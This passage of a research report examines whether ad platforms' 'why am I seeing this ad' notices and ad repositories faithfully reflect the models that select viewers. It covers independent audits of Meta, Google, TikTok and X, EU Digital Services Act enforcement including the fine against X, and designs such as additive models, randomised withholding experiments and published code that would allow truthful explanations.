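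For 17 per cent of the matched Instagram ads, the repository gave a more specific place than the notice. In one example, the advertiser had chosen Bielefeld, a city in north-western Germany, but the notice referred to people whose main location was Germany. This difference matters, although the researchers do not consider it a problem. In the invented shoe campaign, narrowing the advertiser's criteria from Germany to Munich raised the criteria's share of the selection from 0.2 to 5.9 bits, so a notice that replaced the city with the country would have left out nearly everything the advertiser contributed.

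Castleman and Korolova found generic notices beside local ads in the United States. They suspected that the advertisers had set no local criterion and had left Meta's models to find nearby customers. The Bielefeld example suggests another possible explanation, because the German entries show that Meta's notices can omit a local criterion that the advertiser did set.

### A campaign with one criterion

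The researchers also placed their own ad on YouTube to test Google's repository. Google requires a location, so they chose France, but they left age, interests, keywords, devices and language unrestricted. They turned on the settings that let Google's software find an audience.

Google's repository listed three parameters for the campaign: geographical location, demographic information and contextual signals. It attributed all three to the advertiser, who had chosen only the location. Either Google's software used the other two to find viewers and the repository wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or the software did not use them and the repository should not have listed them.

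A single campaign can't establish how common this error is, but the matched ads provide some evidence. Google's repository listed contextual signals for all 189 matched ads, although none of their notices mentioned any. The advertisers or Google's own software may have used context for every ad, or the label may appear by default. In either case, a label that appears on every ad can't help explain why two ads reached different audiences. The researchers tried to run a similar campaign on X, but X did not approve their advertiser account before the study ended.

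Other tests have also found gaps in the repositories. ÖIAT, an Austrian institute for applied telecommunications, examined those of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat and could not find most of the Snapchat ads that had appeared in feeds. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), an earlier test of twelve platforms, criticised X for offering only a data file and found that the repositories were far from compatible. Marketing-Interactive reported that the testers had often seen ads that were missing from the repository, though they considered Google's and LinkedIn's information reliable. In 2026, NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, still rated the transparency tools of X, Snapchat and Pinterest "Negligible".

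### Facebook's notices from 2017 to 2025

The long Facebook collection shows how the notices changed as Meta's models took over more of the choice. Benzaamia and colleagues divide it into three periods:

| Period | Typical content of the notices |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Age, gender, place, language and interests, often with exact values, all attributed to the advertiser |
| 2019–2022 | Also employer, education, video views and contact with pages, with a vaguer line between the advertiser's choices and Facebook's |
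| 2023–2025 | The advertiser's criteria in one part and a summary of the user's activity by topic in another |

The researchers conclude that the notices became clearer about who had made a choice but less specific about the data behind it. The evidence for the loss of detail is uneven. They write that Facebook removed values such as employer and education after 2022, but their table of data fields lists both until 2025. The table does show that two other fields disappeared in 2022, one for a user's "like" of the advertiser's page and one for friends' likes. These dates are approximate because the volunteers' data had gaps whenever Facebook changed its interface.

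Meta announced the 2023 redesign in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), which said the notices would summarise, by topic, how a person's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform" its machine-learning models. The word "may" makes this statement hard to prove false, and a topic that may inform the models in general need not have affected the ad beside the notice. Meta introduced the change on Facebook in February 2023, in Instagram's main feed that October, in Stories in May 2024 and in Reels in April 2025.

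Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), engineers at Meta, explain in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* why a firmer statement is difficult. They report that the inputs to the ad models are extremely complex and that the models make "nonintuitive connections" between activity and ads. The system also chains several models together, and the explanation had to appear within one or two seconds. KernelSHAP took about 2.5 seconds for Patel's small model with twelve attributes, so a similar method would probably need heavy simplification to explain one of Meta's models.

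If the true connection is nonintuitive, a faithful notice will sometimes look wrong, and users asked whether an explanation is clear would favour a more plausible one. The engineers' description does not show that Meta chose plausibility over faithfulness, but it explains why a company that tests its notices on users also needs to check them against the model.

### Australian notices before the redesign

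A larger collection comes from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers also used a browser extension. By February 2023, 1,817 people had supplied 789,557 observations of 336,568 different Facebook ads. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024) analysed the data fields behind the notices. In 40 per cent of the observations, the only reasons given were age or gender and location. Another 27 per cent added an interest, and about 20 per cent mentioned a customer list, earlier contact with the advertiser or a lookalike audience.

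Two of the researchers also recorded 180 ads and notices in their own Facebook and Instagram feeds. An ad for a performing arts centre in Brisbane came with a notice that the centre wanted to reach adults in Australia. The researchers thought it implausible that the centre's ads would go indiscriminately to adults across the country. Either the advertiser had set narrower criteria that the notice left out, or Meta's models had identified likely theatregoers.

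Burgess and colleagues argue that the notices present advertising as if advertisers simply described their audience, although models now do much of the selecting. The number of generic notices fits this argument but can't measure how far it is true, because some advertisers do want to reach everyone and the Bielefeld example shows that a notice can be broader than the criteria. The Australian data also end in the month when Meta began adding activity to its notices. Castleman and Korolova still found mostly generic notices in 2024, after this change.

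The researchers' own feeds produced some notices that seemed false. One researcher read that an advertiser wanted to reach people who had set their gender to female, but this researcher had not done so on Instagram, where the ad appeared. The other saw an ad for children's shoes, supposedly for having interacted with the brand's Facebook and Instagram pages, but was certain of never having done so. That researcher had bought the shoes in a shop and sent a photo of them through Messenger, Meta's chat app. However, people's memories of their own clicks are unreliable, and Meta's data might have come from another account or device. The examples are good reasons to investigate, but weaker evidence than a complete log of an account's actions.

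An earlier paper on the same collection, *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* (Angus, Burgess and colleagues, 2023), found that interests often appeared in sets, such as "Charity and causes" with "Community issues". Camping and investment were among the most common interests in men's notices, and gardening and beauty in women's. When interests overlap this much with one another and with gender, a notice that mentions gardening may be using it as a readable label for a largely unrelated pattern.

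### Checking TikTok's reasons against a log

Automated accounts give researchers a complete log of account activity, which volunteers do not. Mousavi and colleagues used such accounts to collect TikTok videos and the platform's explanations for recommending them, then compared each explanation with the video's metadata and everything the account had done. Some accounts only watched videos, while others liked them, shared them or followed their creators, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*.

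TikTok picks its explanations from a short list of reasons. According to Social Media Today, the reasons TikTok announced include what a person watches, likes, shares, comments on or searches for, which accounts they follow, and what is new or popular in their region. Using such a list may help explain why, for 34 per cent of the videos shown to an account that had never commented, TikTok said the user had commented on similar ones. The software might have detected only that some kind of interaction mattered, then picked the wrong one from the list. This is a guess, because Mousavi and colleagues could not see how TikTok generates the text.

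The test is less reliable for actions that an account did perform. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* requested its automated accounts' data under the GDPR and found signs that the recommender had not always taken explicit actions such as likes into account. Following someone through TikTok's website did not seem to work even for ordinary users. A researcher who had made an account follow a cooking channel could therefore think an explanation was wrong to leave out the follow, even though TikTok might never have used it.

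*When 'For You' Isn't For You* describes a newer technique that makes stronger tests possible. It copies a TikTok account's viewing history by sending the same network traffic from a new account, so researchers can give the copies different instructions and compare what they see. In 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce a topic, but many feeds filled up with the topic again once the account went back to watching it. The study tested TikTok's controls, not its explanations, but researchers could use the same technique to find out whether comments affect the feed at all, by having one copy comment on videos while another does not.

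### What outsiders cannot observe

An outsider could not rerun a past auction even with a complete collection of notices and ads, because that requires the model version used at the time and the scores of the competing ads. Copied accounts take part in their own auctions, so they show an action's usual effect but not its effect in the past auction.

Some differences between models also don't affect what people see. For example, when exactly the same people visited the shoe shop's site and followed running accounts, a formula that used only the visits gave each real user the same score as one that used only the accounts. An experimenter could tell the two formulas apart by creating an account that visits the shop and follows nobody. It is much harder to create accounts that differ only in a data broker's record, or in one of the 72 numbers Meta uses to describe a user.

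Burgess and colleagues propose that platforms publish, for every ad, both the audience the advertiser intended and the audience that saw it. For an ad like the one for lumber jobs, this would show that the platform delivered it mostly to men even though the advertiser had not asked for that. Researchers would no longer have to buy ads to find such differences, but the figures would still not explain why the model selected a particular man to see the ad.

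## Official audits and regulators' findings

Outsiders cannot rerun a past ad auction, but EU law gives auditors and regulators access to the records and models needed to attempt it. The largest platforms must hire independent auditors every year, and the European Commission, which supervises those platforms, can demand data and explanations directly.

### Who may look inside a platform

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers many duties, including those on ad notices, recommender systems and ad repositories. The platform must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. For each duty, the auditors' conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform then has three months to publish the report and an account of how it will follow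 the auditors' recommendations, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

The Commission itself can go further by requesting information, inspecting a company's premises, and requiring staff to explain the company's algorithms and data handling. Article 72 also lets it order access to a platform's databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. If it finds an infringement, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. None of these powers requires the Commission to accept a platform's own account of why someone saw an ad.

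### What the first auditors tested

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covers three rules: users' options for changing their recommendations, the ban on profiling-based ads to minors, and the ban on ads that use sensitive data for profiling. It leaves out the ad notice and the written statement of main parameters, so it cannot show whether auditors checked that those texts were true, but it does show what they accepted as evidence about learned models.

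| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options for changing recommendations | Compared the system's output before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about every change to the system |
| No profiling-based ads to minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
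| No ads based on sensitive profiling | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for campaign data | Tested that the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

YouTube's auditors came closest to testing whether a platform's stated parameters match its system. They changed the options, looked at the recommendations and concluded that the user's choices "influence the main parameters", but they didn't measure the size of the effect. If the feed changes when a user switches off their viewing history, viewing history matters, but the published list could still omit something that matters more. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors reported only that a working control was present. Solarova and colleagues found those two reports nearly identical, although the services have different users.

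KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it could not determine whether the options had altered the recommendations properly throughout the audit period because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties. EY published neither a method nor an error rate for YouTube's age sorting. A positive conclusion may therefore mean that the auditor asked for less evidence. Auditors also have a commercial reason to ask for less, since the platforms choose and pay them, though nothing in the four reports proves that this influenced the results.

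Comparing outputs would also miss part of what the law requires. The EDPB advises that when a user chooses recommendations without profiling, the platform should stop collecting and processing their data for profiling while that choice is in effect. A feed could look unpersonalised even if the profiling continued.

The tests for sensitive data covered only the advertiser's side. Even if advertisers cannot select "diabetes" as a targeting criterion, the delivery model may learn from people's activity who is likely to click on an ad for glucose meters. A keyword filter that checks the ad's wording would not detect this either. Meta's contract assigns responsibility for the data used in a campaign, but the ban also binds the platform, and according to the EDPB it applies even where data protection law would otherwise let the platform process the data. The auditors therefore checked the part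 of the process that is easiest to document, which is also the part that ad notices tend to describe.

Solarova and colleagues blame the auditing tradition. The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. Its techniques include inspecting documents and samples of code, watching a procedure, questioning managers, and confirming information with third parties. These techniques suit a ledger or an approval process, which stays the same until someone changes it, but not a model that the company keeps retraining. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the standard also allows "re-performance", in which the auditor carries out a procedure independently. Rerunning a model without an input named in the notice seems to qualify.

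Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe deeper tests. They propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds, as academic researchers do. That would catch ads reaching minors through profiling, for example, but an auditor with legal access can do more than simulate users.

An auditor could inexpensively test a random sample of ad explanations by checking every action they mention against the platform's logs. At the 34 per cent error rate that Mousavi and colleagues found for one TikTok account, a sample of 20 explanations would give the auditor a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one false mention. Even if only 1 per cent were false, a sample of 300 would give a 95 per cent chance. The auditor would have to rerun the model to catch explanations that cite a real action the model ignored.

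### A repository that passed its audit

The clearest example of an audit of an ad repository comes from the case against X. In 2024, X's auditors concluded that it complied with Article 39, which expressly requires the repository to have an API, an interface through which other software can query it. Yet they reported that their test of the API had failed with an error message, even though they held every type of account they believed they needed. They also called the search results "overly challenging for the average user".

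X cited the positive conclusion in its defence. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value", and that the failed API test alone pointed to a breach. X's 2025 audit report gave no conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. KPMG gave a similar reason for withholding its opinion on TikTok's duty to protect minors. An investigation can therefore leave a duty without an audit conclusion when doubts about it are greatest.

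The Commission fined X €120 million for three infringements, of which the repository was one. The others concerned its blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. It contains detailed findings about the repository:

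- **Search.** Users had to enter one advertiser, one country and a period. They could not search by an ad's content or by the main parameters.
- **Delay.** Every report took at least 200 seconds, even an empty one, because the software waited for the browser to ask 100 times whether it was ready. The Commission's staff sent the requests faster and got reports in 15 seconds.
- **Missing ads.** A French researcher looked for 250 randomly chosen ads that users in France had seen and found only 58 per cent of them. In a larger sample from big advertisers, 5,768 of 11,045 ads were there.
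- **Missing content.** X gave a link to each ad instead of a copy, so the content disappeared if the advertiser deleted the post.

X objected that 250 ads were too few. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain why four in ten were missing. X also pointed out that Mozilla's researchers had found its repository accurate. They had checked ten ads the day after one user saw them, whereas the French sample covered more than seven months. The Commission suggested that this difference in timing might explain the conflicting results, since the gaps seemed to affect older ads.

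The Commission held that users must be able to search for ads by their main parameters, which helps anyone who wants to study those parameters. A researcher looking for ads aimed at people interested in gambling should not have to guess the advertisers' names first. But the Commission did not base its finding of infringement on any listed parameter being false. Benzaamia and colleagues found X notices and repository entries that gave different interests for the same ad, and the decision does not resolve such conflicts.

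One passage in the European Commission's decision supports a narrow view of what the repository must contain. The Commission writes that Article 39's duty of "reasonable efforts" on accuracy "simply means" trying to collect accurate and complete information from the advertiser. An advertiser can supply its targeting criteria but does not know how the delivery model used them. The Commission may not have meant to settle the question, because it was rejecting X's claim that reasonable efforts were also enough for the search tool. It also quotes the recital that calls for both targeting and delivery criteria.

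The Commission could prove these infringements without examining X's ad models. Fabbri observes that the Commission relied largely on outside studies, interviews and its own trials, most of which a researcher without confidential access could repeat. The Commission called its evidence sufficient because the infringements were "self-explanatory". A false statement about a model would seldom be so obvious. The Commission had asked X about its ad notices and recommender statements in October 2023, before it opened the case, but the decision contains no finding on either.

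### Commitments from TikTok and AliExpress

TikTok avoided a fine over its ad repository by agreeing to change it. In May 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the repository gave inadequate information about the content of ads, their targeting criteria and who had paid for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over advertisement repository breach*. The Commission made TikTok's commitments binding on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X. In a press release reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, it said the commitments met all its concerns.

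TikTok promised to show each ad as it appears in the feed, to update the repository within 24 hours and to add search filters. It also promised to provide both the targeting options the advertiser selected and the gender, age group and country of the users the ad reached. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports deadlines of two to twelve months, so the last falls in December 2026.

Burgess and colleagues similarly propose that platforms publish both the intended and the actual audience. Suppose an advertiser selects all adults, half of the eligible users are women, and 90 per cent of the people who see the ad are men. The entry would show that delivery had favoured men.

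In this example, a man was 1.8 times as likely to see the ad as the average eligible person, which amounts to 0.85 bits. Delivery in the hypothetical German campaign took ten bits, so audience figures like these would leave more than nine bits unexplained.

The nearest official action on the notices themselves concerns the marketplace AliExpress. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), the company committed to label every ad and let users click the label for information "such as the main targeting criteria". "Targeting criteria" could mean only the advertiser's choices, which would be narrower than the "main parameters" in Article 26. The Commission did not define the term in its announcement, though any fuller text of the commitments may be more precise.

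AliExpress also promised to explain in plain language how it recommends products. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, calls this promise too vague and argues that the company should disclose all its categories of input data and their weights. An inspector could use a list of inputs to prove that an explanation cites data the system never receives. The weights would be less useful, because in a large neural network no single weight corresponds to "your purchases".

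The commitments last five years, and an independent trustee reports to the Commission on how AliExpress carries them out. Breaking them would breach the DSA. This arrangement could support regular tests of the ad labels, but the announcement gives the trustee no measure of accuracy. In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to do enough about the sale of illegal products, as Fortune (2026) reported, and not for misleading users about why they saw an ad. However, Lewis Silkin (2026), in an article on the fine, lists the recommender and advertising systems among the subjects the Commission examined.

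### No known ruling on an unfaithful notice

As of early December 2026, no EU authority is known to have ruled that an ad notice was unfaithful to the model that helped choose its recipient. The known decisions and commitments concern whether information exists, whether people can find it and whether it covers the required subjects. They don't establish whether the notices are true. They also don't provide an official test for "main parameters" in Article 26, so a platform that wants to comply cannot look up which comparison or attribution method a regulator would accept.

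Regulators' public silence is weak evidence about what they have examined in private. Fabbri reports that the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects, including its requests for information, should stay confidential. The Commission could therefore have questioned a platform about its notices and dropped the matter without telling the public.

Courts can also act without determining how a model works. In a Dutch case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, judges ordered Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram offer a feed without profiling. Fabbri recounts that Meta gave no technical explanation or justification for its design at the first hearing. On appeal, Meta dropped its objections to changing the interface. The judges could assess the interface by looking at it, but a user who challenged a notice would need the platform's records, and perhaps a court-appointed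 expert to rerun the model.

The European Commission has begun to review the rules. According to its *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published on 29 October, the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harm from their advertising systems work. The study also identifies gaps in EU law and warns that growing use of AI could widen the mismatch between the advertising market and the law's aims. Its criticism of the DSA concerns the effectiveness of safeguards and is not a finding that particular notices are false.

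On 4 November 2026, the Commission asked researchers, journalists, platforms and advertisers for evidence to help it write guidelines on ad repositories, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The consultation closed on 2 December. X had complained that there were no guidelines, and the Commission had answered that the DSA allows it to issue them but does not require it to do so before enforcing Article 39.

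The guidelines could extend TikTok's audience figures to every large platform. They are less likely to determine how a platform should identify the main parameters, because Article 39 provides for guidelines on the structure, organisation and functions of repositories. They would also not govern the notice beside the ad, which falls under Article 26. Changing that article would require legislation. The Commission is separately collecting views for an evaluation of the whole DSA, as announced in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

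## Systems for which a true statement can be made

A platform can write true notices without waiting for an official definition of main parameters. It can choose ads by a simple rule or with a model that adds up separate effects. If it keeps a complex model, it can describe groups of users instead of individuals, or let people inspect the model. These options reduce the platform's income or secrecy, or require more computing time, and some of them explain something other than what the user asked.

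### Rules that decide who sees the ad

Suppose a running magazine's website uses contextual advertising and shows the shoe shop's ad to everyone who opens an article on marathon training. The rule is the whole decision, so the notice can state it exactly:

> "You are seeing this ad because you opened an article about marathon training. We did not use any information about you to choose it."

An inspector can check the second sentence by confirming that the software received no personal data. The notice can be false even when the ad matches the page, for example if several running shops compete for the slot and the website uses the reader's past clicks to choose between them.

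A customer list can come almost as close. In the invented German campaign, the shop's list accounted for 9.2 of the 10.2 bits of selection, and the notice could read:

> "The shoe shop gave us a customer list that includes your email address. We showed this ad only to people on that list."

This is true only if the platform shows the ad only to people on the list, which is not always Meta's default. The notice also doesn't explain why only 60,000 of the 120,000 customers saw the ad. The platform could explain that too if it chose the 60,000 at random and told them so, but the shop would then pay to reach many customers who were unlikely to buy.

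A platform that uses simple rules loses the extra income that predictions bring in. In the invented auction between the shoe shop and the insurer, the platform expected €20 per thousand showings from the first user and €15 from the neighbour, an average of €17.50. If it couldn't tell the two apart, it would have to use the shoe ad's average click rate of 1.5 per cent. Both ads would then score 15, and the platform's expected income would fall by 14 per cent. The real loss depends on how much people differ and how much the page already reveals about its readers.

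Systems built on learned models also contain some simple rules. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version of the code that X had published for its "For You" feed. The code drops every post older than 48 hours before ranking, and it inserts ads at fixed positions. X could therefore truthfully explain why an ad appeared at a certain point in the feed, but not why that particular ad was chosen.

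### Models that add up separate effects

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several factors and adds them up. Lenders in the United States can use it to find the "principal reasons" they must give for a refusal. For example, a lender might accept anyone with at least 150 points and refuse an applicant with 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
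|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 80% of credit limit in use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| Oldest account is 3 years old | 25 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| One recent credit application | 30 | 25 | −5 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 50 | 160 | 60 |

The lender can read the reasons straight from the table. The points for one factor never depend on another, so the shortfalls add up exactly, and leave-one-out and Shapley values both reproduce them. The comparison group still affects the order. Late payments come first in a comparison with people who just passed, and credit use comes first in a comparison with all applicants. Both groups appear as examples in the official American guidance, so the lender has to name the one it used:

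> "You had 100 points and needed 150. Compared with applicants who just passed, you had 30 fewer points for late payments and 20 fewer for credit use."

The applicant can't tell from these numbers what to change. The impossibility theorem in Bilodeau and colleagues applies even to a single curve, so the applicant can't infer from a shortfall of 20 points whether using slightly less credit would help. But a scorecard is short enough for the lender to publish the whole scale. Suppose it gives 25 points for using more than 70 per cent of the limit, 45 for using 30 to 70 per cent, and 75 for using less than 30 per cent. The applicant can then see that going from 80 to 75 per cent would not change the score, while going below 30 per cent would add 50 points and reach the pass mark.

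Correlated factors can still make this advice wrong. The calculation holds the other factors constant, but an applicant might lower the share of credit in use by opening another credit card. If the lender deducts 15 points for the extra application, the new total is 135 and the lender refuses again. People who pay late also tend to use much of their credit, so the lender could probably move some points from one factor to the other and predict defaults about as well. The stated reasons are true of this lender's scorecard, but they don't show that late payments cause defaults. A factor such as postcode may also be worth points only because it is a proxy for something missing from the scorecard.

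A platform could build an ad model in the same way. The original shoe-ad formula, 10·max(A, B) + 2·C, is not additive, because the value of a shop visit (A) depends on whether the user follows running accounts (B). If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the additive formula with the smallest average squared error is

$$2.5 + 5A + 5B + 2C$$

Every score is now wrong by 2.5 points. A user with both running signals scores too high, as does a user with neither, and a user with just one scores too low. In return, the platform can make a statement that was false under the original formula:

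> "If you unfollow running accounts, this ad will score 5 points lower for you."

Additive models seem to lose little accuracy on ordinary tables of data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 datasets in which seven additive models were competitive with five models that are harder to interpret, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

Many newer additive models also include the joint effects of pairs of inputs. A pair term could represent max(A, B) exactly, and the notice would then treat the two running signals as one factor. But pair terms can make a model hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that their shapes are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricted each pair to a simple bell-shaped surface and came close to the accuracy of the more complex models on six datasets. The number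 of terms also matters, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports an average of 88.7 interactions for one existing type of model and 6.6 for its own.

These results are weak evidence about ads. *DGenCTR* (2025), a paper on click prediction, finds that making the usual models more complex brings diminishing returns. This may mean a simpler model would perform almost as well, but diminishing returns among complex models don't show how much worse an additive model would perform. There is no known measurement of that difference from 2025 or 2026. Even a small difference could be expensive for a large platform.

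An additive ad model might have thousands of factors that each add a tiny amount, so a readable notice needs a model that is additive and has few factors.

### Experiments that withhold one kind of data

A platform that keeps a complex model can still find out how a kind of data changes the ads that people see. Suppose it wants to test data from other companies' websites:

1. It picks 200,000 users at random and divides them at random into two equal groups.
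2. For a month, it withholds those data from every model that chooses ads for one group. The other group's ads work as usual.
3. It counts how many people in each group saw the shoe shop's ad.

If 5 per cent of the usual group saw the ad and 3 per cent of the other group did, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Because the platform assigned people at random, the groups differ only by chance in everything else, including traits that nobody recorded. The withheld data must therefore have caused nearly all of the difference. The platform can reach this conclusion without an attribution method and without understanding the model, and tell users:

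> "For one month, we stopped using data from other websites for 100,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 3 in 100 saw this shop's ad, compared with 5 in 100 when we used the data."

An auditor can repeat the test by drawing new groups, checking that the models did not receive the data, and counting the ads in the platform's logs. If the effect changes after the platform retrains its models, the auditor can report the new effect. The necessary tools already exist. Meta assigns users at random when advertisers compare versions of a campaign, and X's configuration system can give different settings to different experiment groups, according to Bekavac and Mayer.

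Outsiders have to rely on weaker comparisons. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used histories supplied by 347 TikTok users. It counted a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's earlier activity, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked. By this measure, TikTok personalised 30 to 50 per cent of the first thousand videos, and liking and following were the main drivers. But a user who liked a running video might have received more of them even without liking it. The study's automated accounts can't separate the effects of liking and following either, because the accounts that liked half of their videos also followed creators half of the time. TikTok could settle the question by withholding only the likes from its recommender for a random group of users.

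A test that withholds one kind of data at a time can also miss a factor that the model uses. In the original shoe-ad formula, the shop visit and the running accounts can substitute for each other, so the platform would need four groups to find that they matter: one with all the data, one without the shop visit, one without the running accounts, and one without either. Ten kinds of data have 1,024 combinations, so the platform would have to choose which ones to test.

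The platform also has to train its models on data with gaps, as in the laboratory removal tests, and should give each group its own share of the shop's budget. Otherwise, money that the shop doesn't spend on one group may pay for more ads in the other and exaggerate the difference.

Even a perfect experiment doesn't explain why a particular person saw an ad, because nobody is in both groups at once. Out of every 100 people in the usual group, 5 saw the shoe ad. About 3 would have seen it without the data, so at least 2 of the 5 saw it because of the data. All 5 could have seen it because of the data if the data also steered the ad away from 3 other people. The result doesn't identify those viewers. It is therefore better suited to the general statement about recommendations that Article 27 requires than to the notice beside an ad, where it could only supplement the personal reasons.

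### Published code

According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm. The releases show how a true statement can become impossible when a model replaces a rule. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by four for their followers and by two for other people, as Bekavac and Mayer found. X could have told a user who didn't follow the author:

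> "We doubled this post's score because its author has a blue checkmark."

By 2025, those multipliers had disappeared or were in code that no longer ran. The checkmark had become one input to a ranking model that X did not release. It might still raise a post's score, but the published code did not show by how much.

Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depended on something X had withheld. The ranking model was missing, and all 30 weights for combining its predictions had the placeholder value of zero. The release also still contained code that the current feed never used, and a reader who missed this could have described rules that X had already abandoned.

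X published a rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to release all the code that determined which posts and ads people saw and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and that nobody could use it for an audit. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that any political preferences now lay in the trained model instead of the source code. The institute also noted that the training data, final model and ranking weights appeared to be missing.

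Later releases filled some of these gaps. In May, X added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run, along with components for ads, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August X added the weights it actually used and the code that filters posts. X also began testing a tool that lets selected users download the labels that may limit their posts' visibility, according to Social Media Today.

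The published weights make the last step of the calculation readable, because X adds up its predictions of how a user will react. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the August weights cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If the model predicts a 4 per cent chance of a reply, replies now add 0.2 to the post's score instead of 0.54. X could truthfully write:

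> "Our model predicted a 4 per cent chance that you would reply to this post, which added 0.2 to its score."

The weights don't explain why the model predicted 4 per cent. They are also used to rank posts rather than ads, so an ad notice would need the corresponding details of the ad auction.

Published code can support a claim that X did not use something, but only for the parts that X released. The 2025 code could label each post by political leaning, with a comment that the label did not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter or model input that used the label, but they could not rule out that unreleased systems did. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this. Cryptographic proofs could in principle also provide this check.

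A new system can avoid some of these problems if its designers make it readable from the start. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change. But MySky doesn't have to earn Meta's advertising income, so it doesn't show whether a large ad platform could afford the same design.

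### Readable reasons from a complex model

Someone who can run a complex model can also search for the parts of a person's history that mattered. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) re-examines a method called LXR, which trains a second model to score the items in a user's history. Removing the highest-scoring items should make the recommendation drop out of the top results. The second model may guess wrong, but the platform can test each guess by running the recommender again without those items. If the recommendation disappears, this sentence is true:

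> "Without these three videos in your history, we would not have recommended this one."

The platform pays for the extra runs. It may also find several sets of videos that pass the test, which leaves room for cherry-picking.

Other researchers try to translate the model's internal numbers into concepts. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) look for features that each have a single meaning. A common tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large set. People then name a feature by looking at the users or items that activate it.

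Suppose a platform finds a feature that seems to stand for an interest in running. Out of 100 randomly chosen users who activate it, 92 often watch running videos. The notice "you are interested in running" could be false for the other eight, but a more careful sentence would be true for everyone:

> "Our model gave you a trait that it mostly gives to people who watch running videos. Without that trait, this ad would have scored 7 instead of 12."

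To justify the second sentence, the platform has to switch the feature off and recalculate the score. It also has to allow for errors in the rewriting. If rewriting the numbers lowers the score from 12 to 9, and switching off the feature then lowers it to 7, only the fall from 9 to 7 is due to the running trait. The notice would exaggerate the trait's effect by attributing the whole fall from 12 to 7 to it.

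An inactive feature is harder to interpret than an active one. A sparse autoencoder may learn one feature for sport and another for marathons, and only the marathon feature may activate for people who run marathons. If the platform relied on the inactive sport feature, it could wrongly tell a marathon runner that an interest in sport played no part in the targeting. To rule that out, the platform would have to switch off the related features together and see whether the score changed.

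## What this evidence means for overseeing advanced AI through explanations

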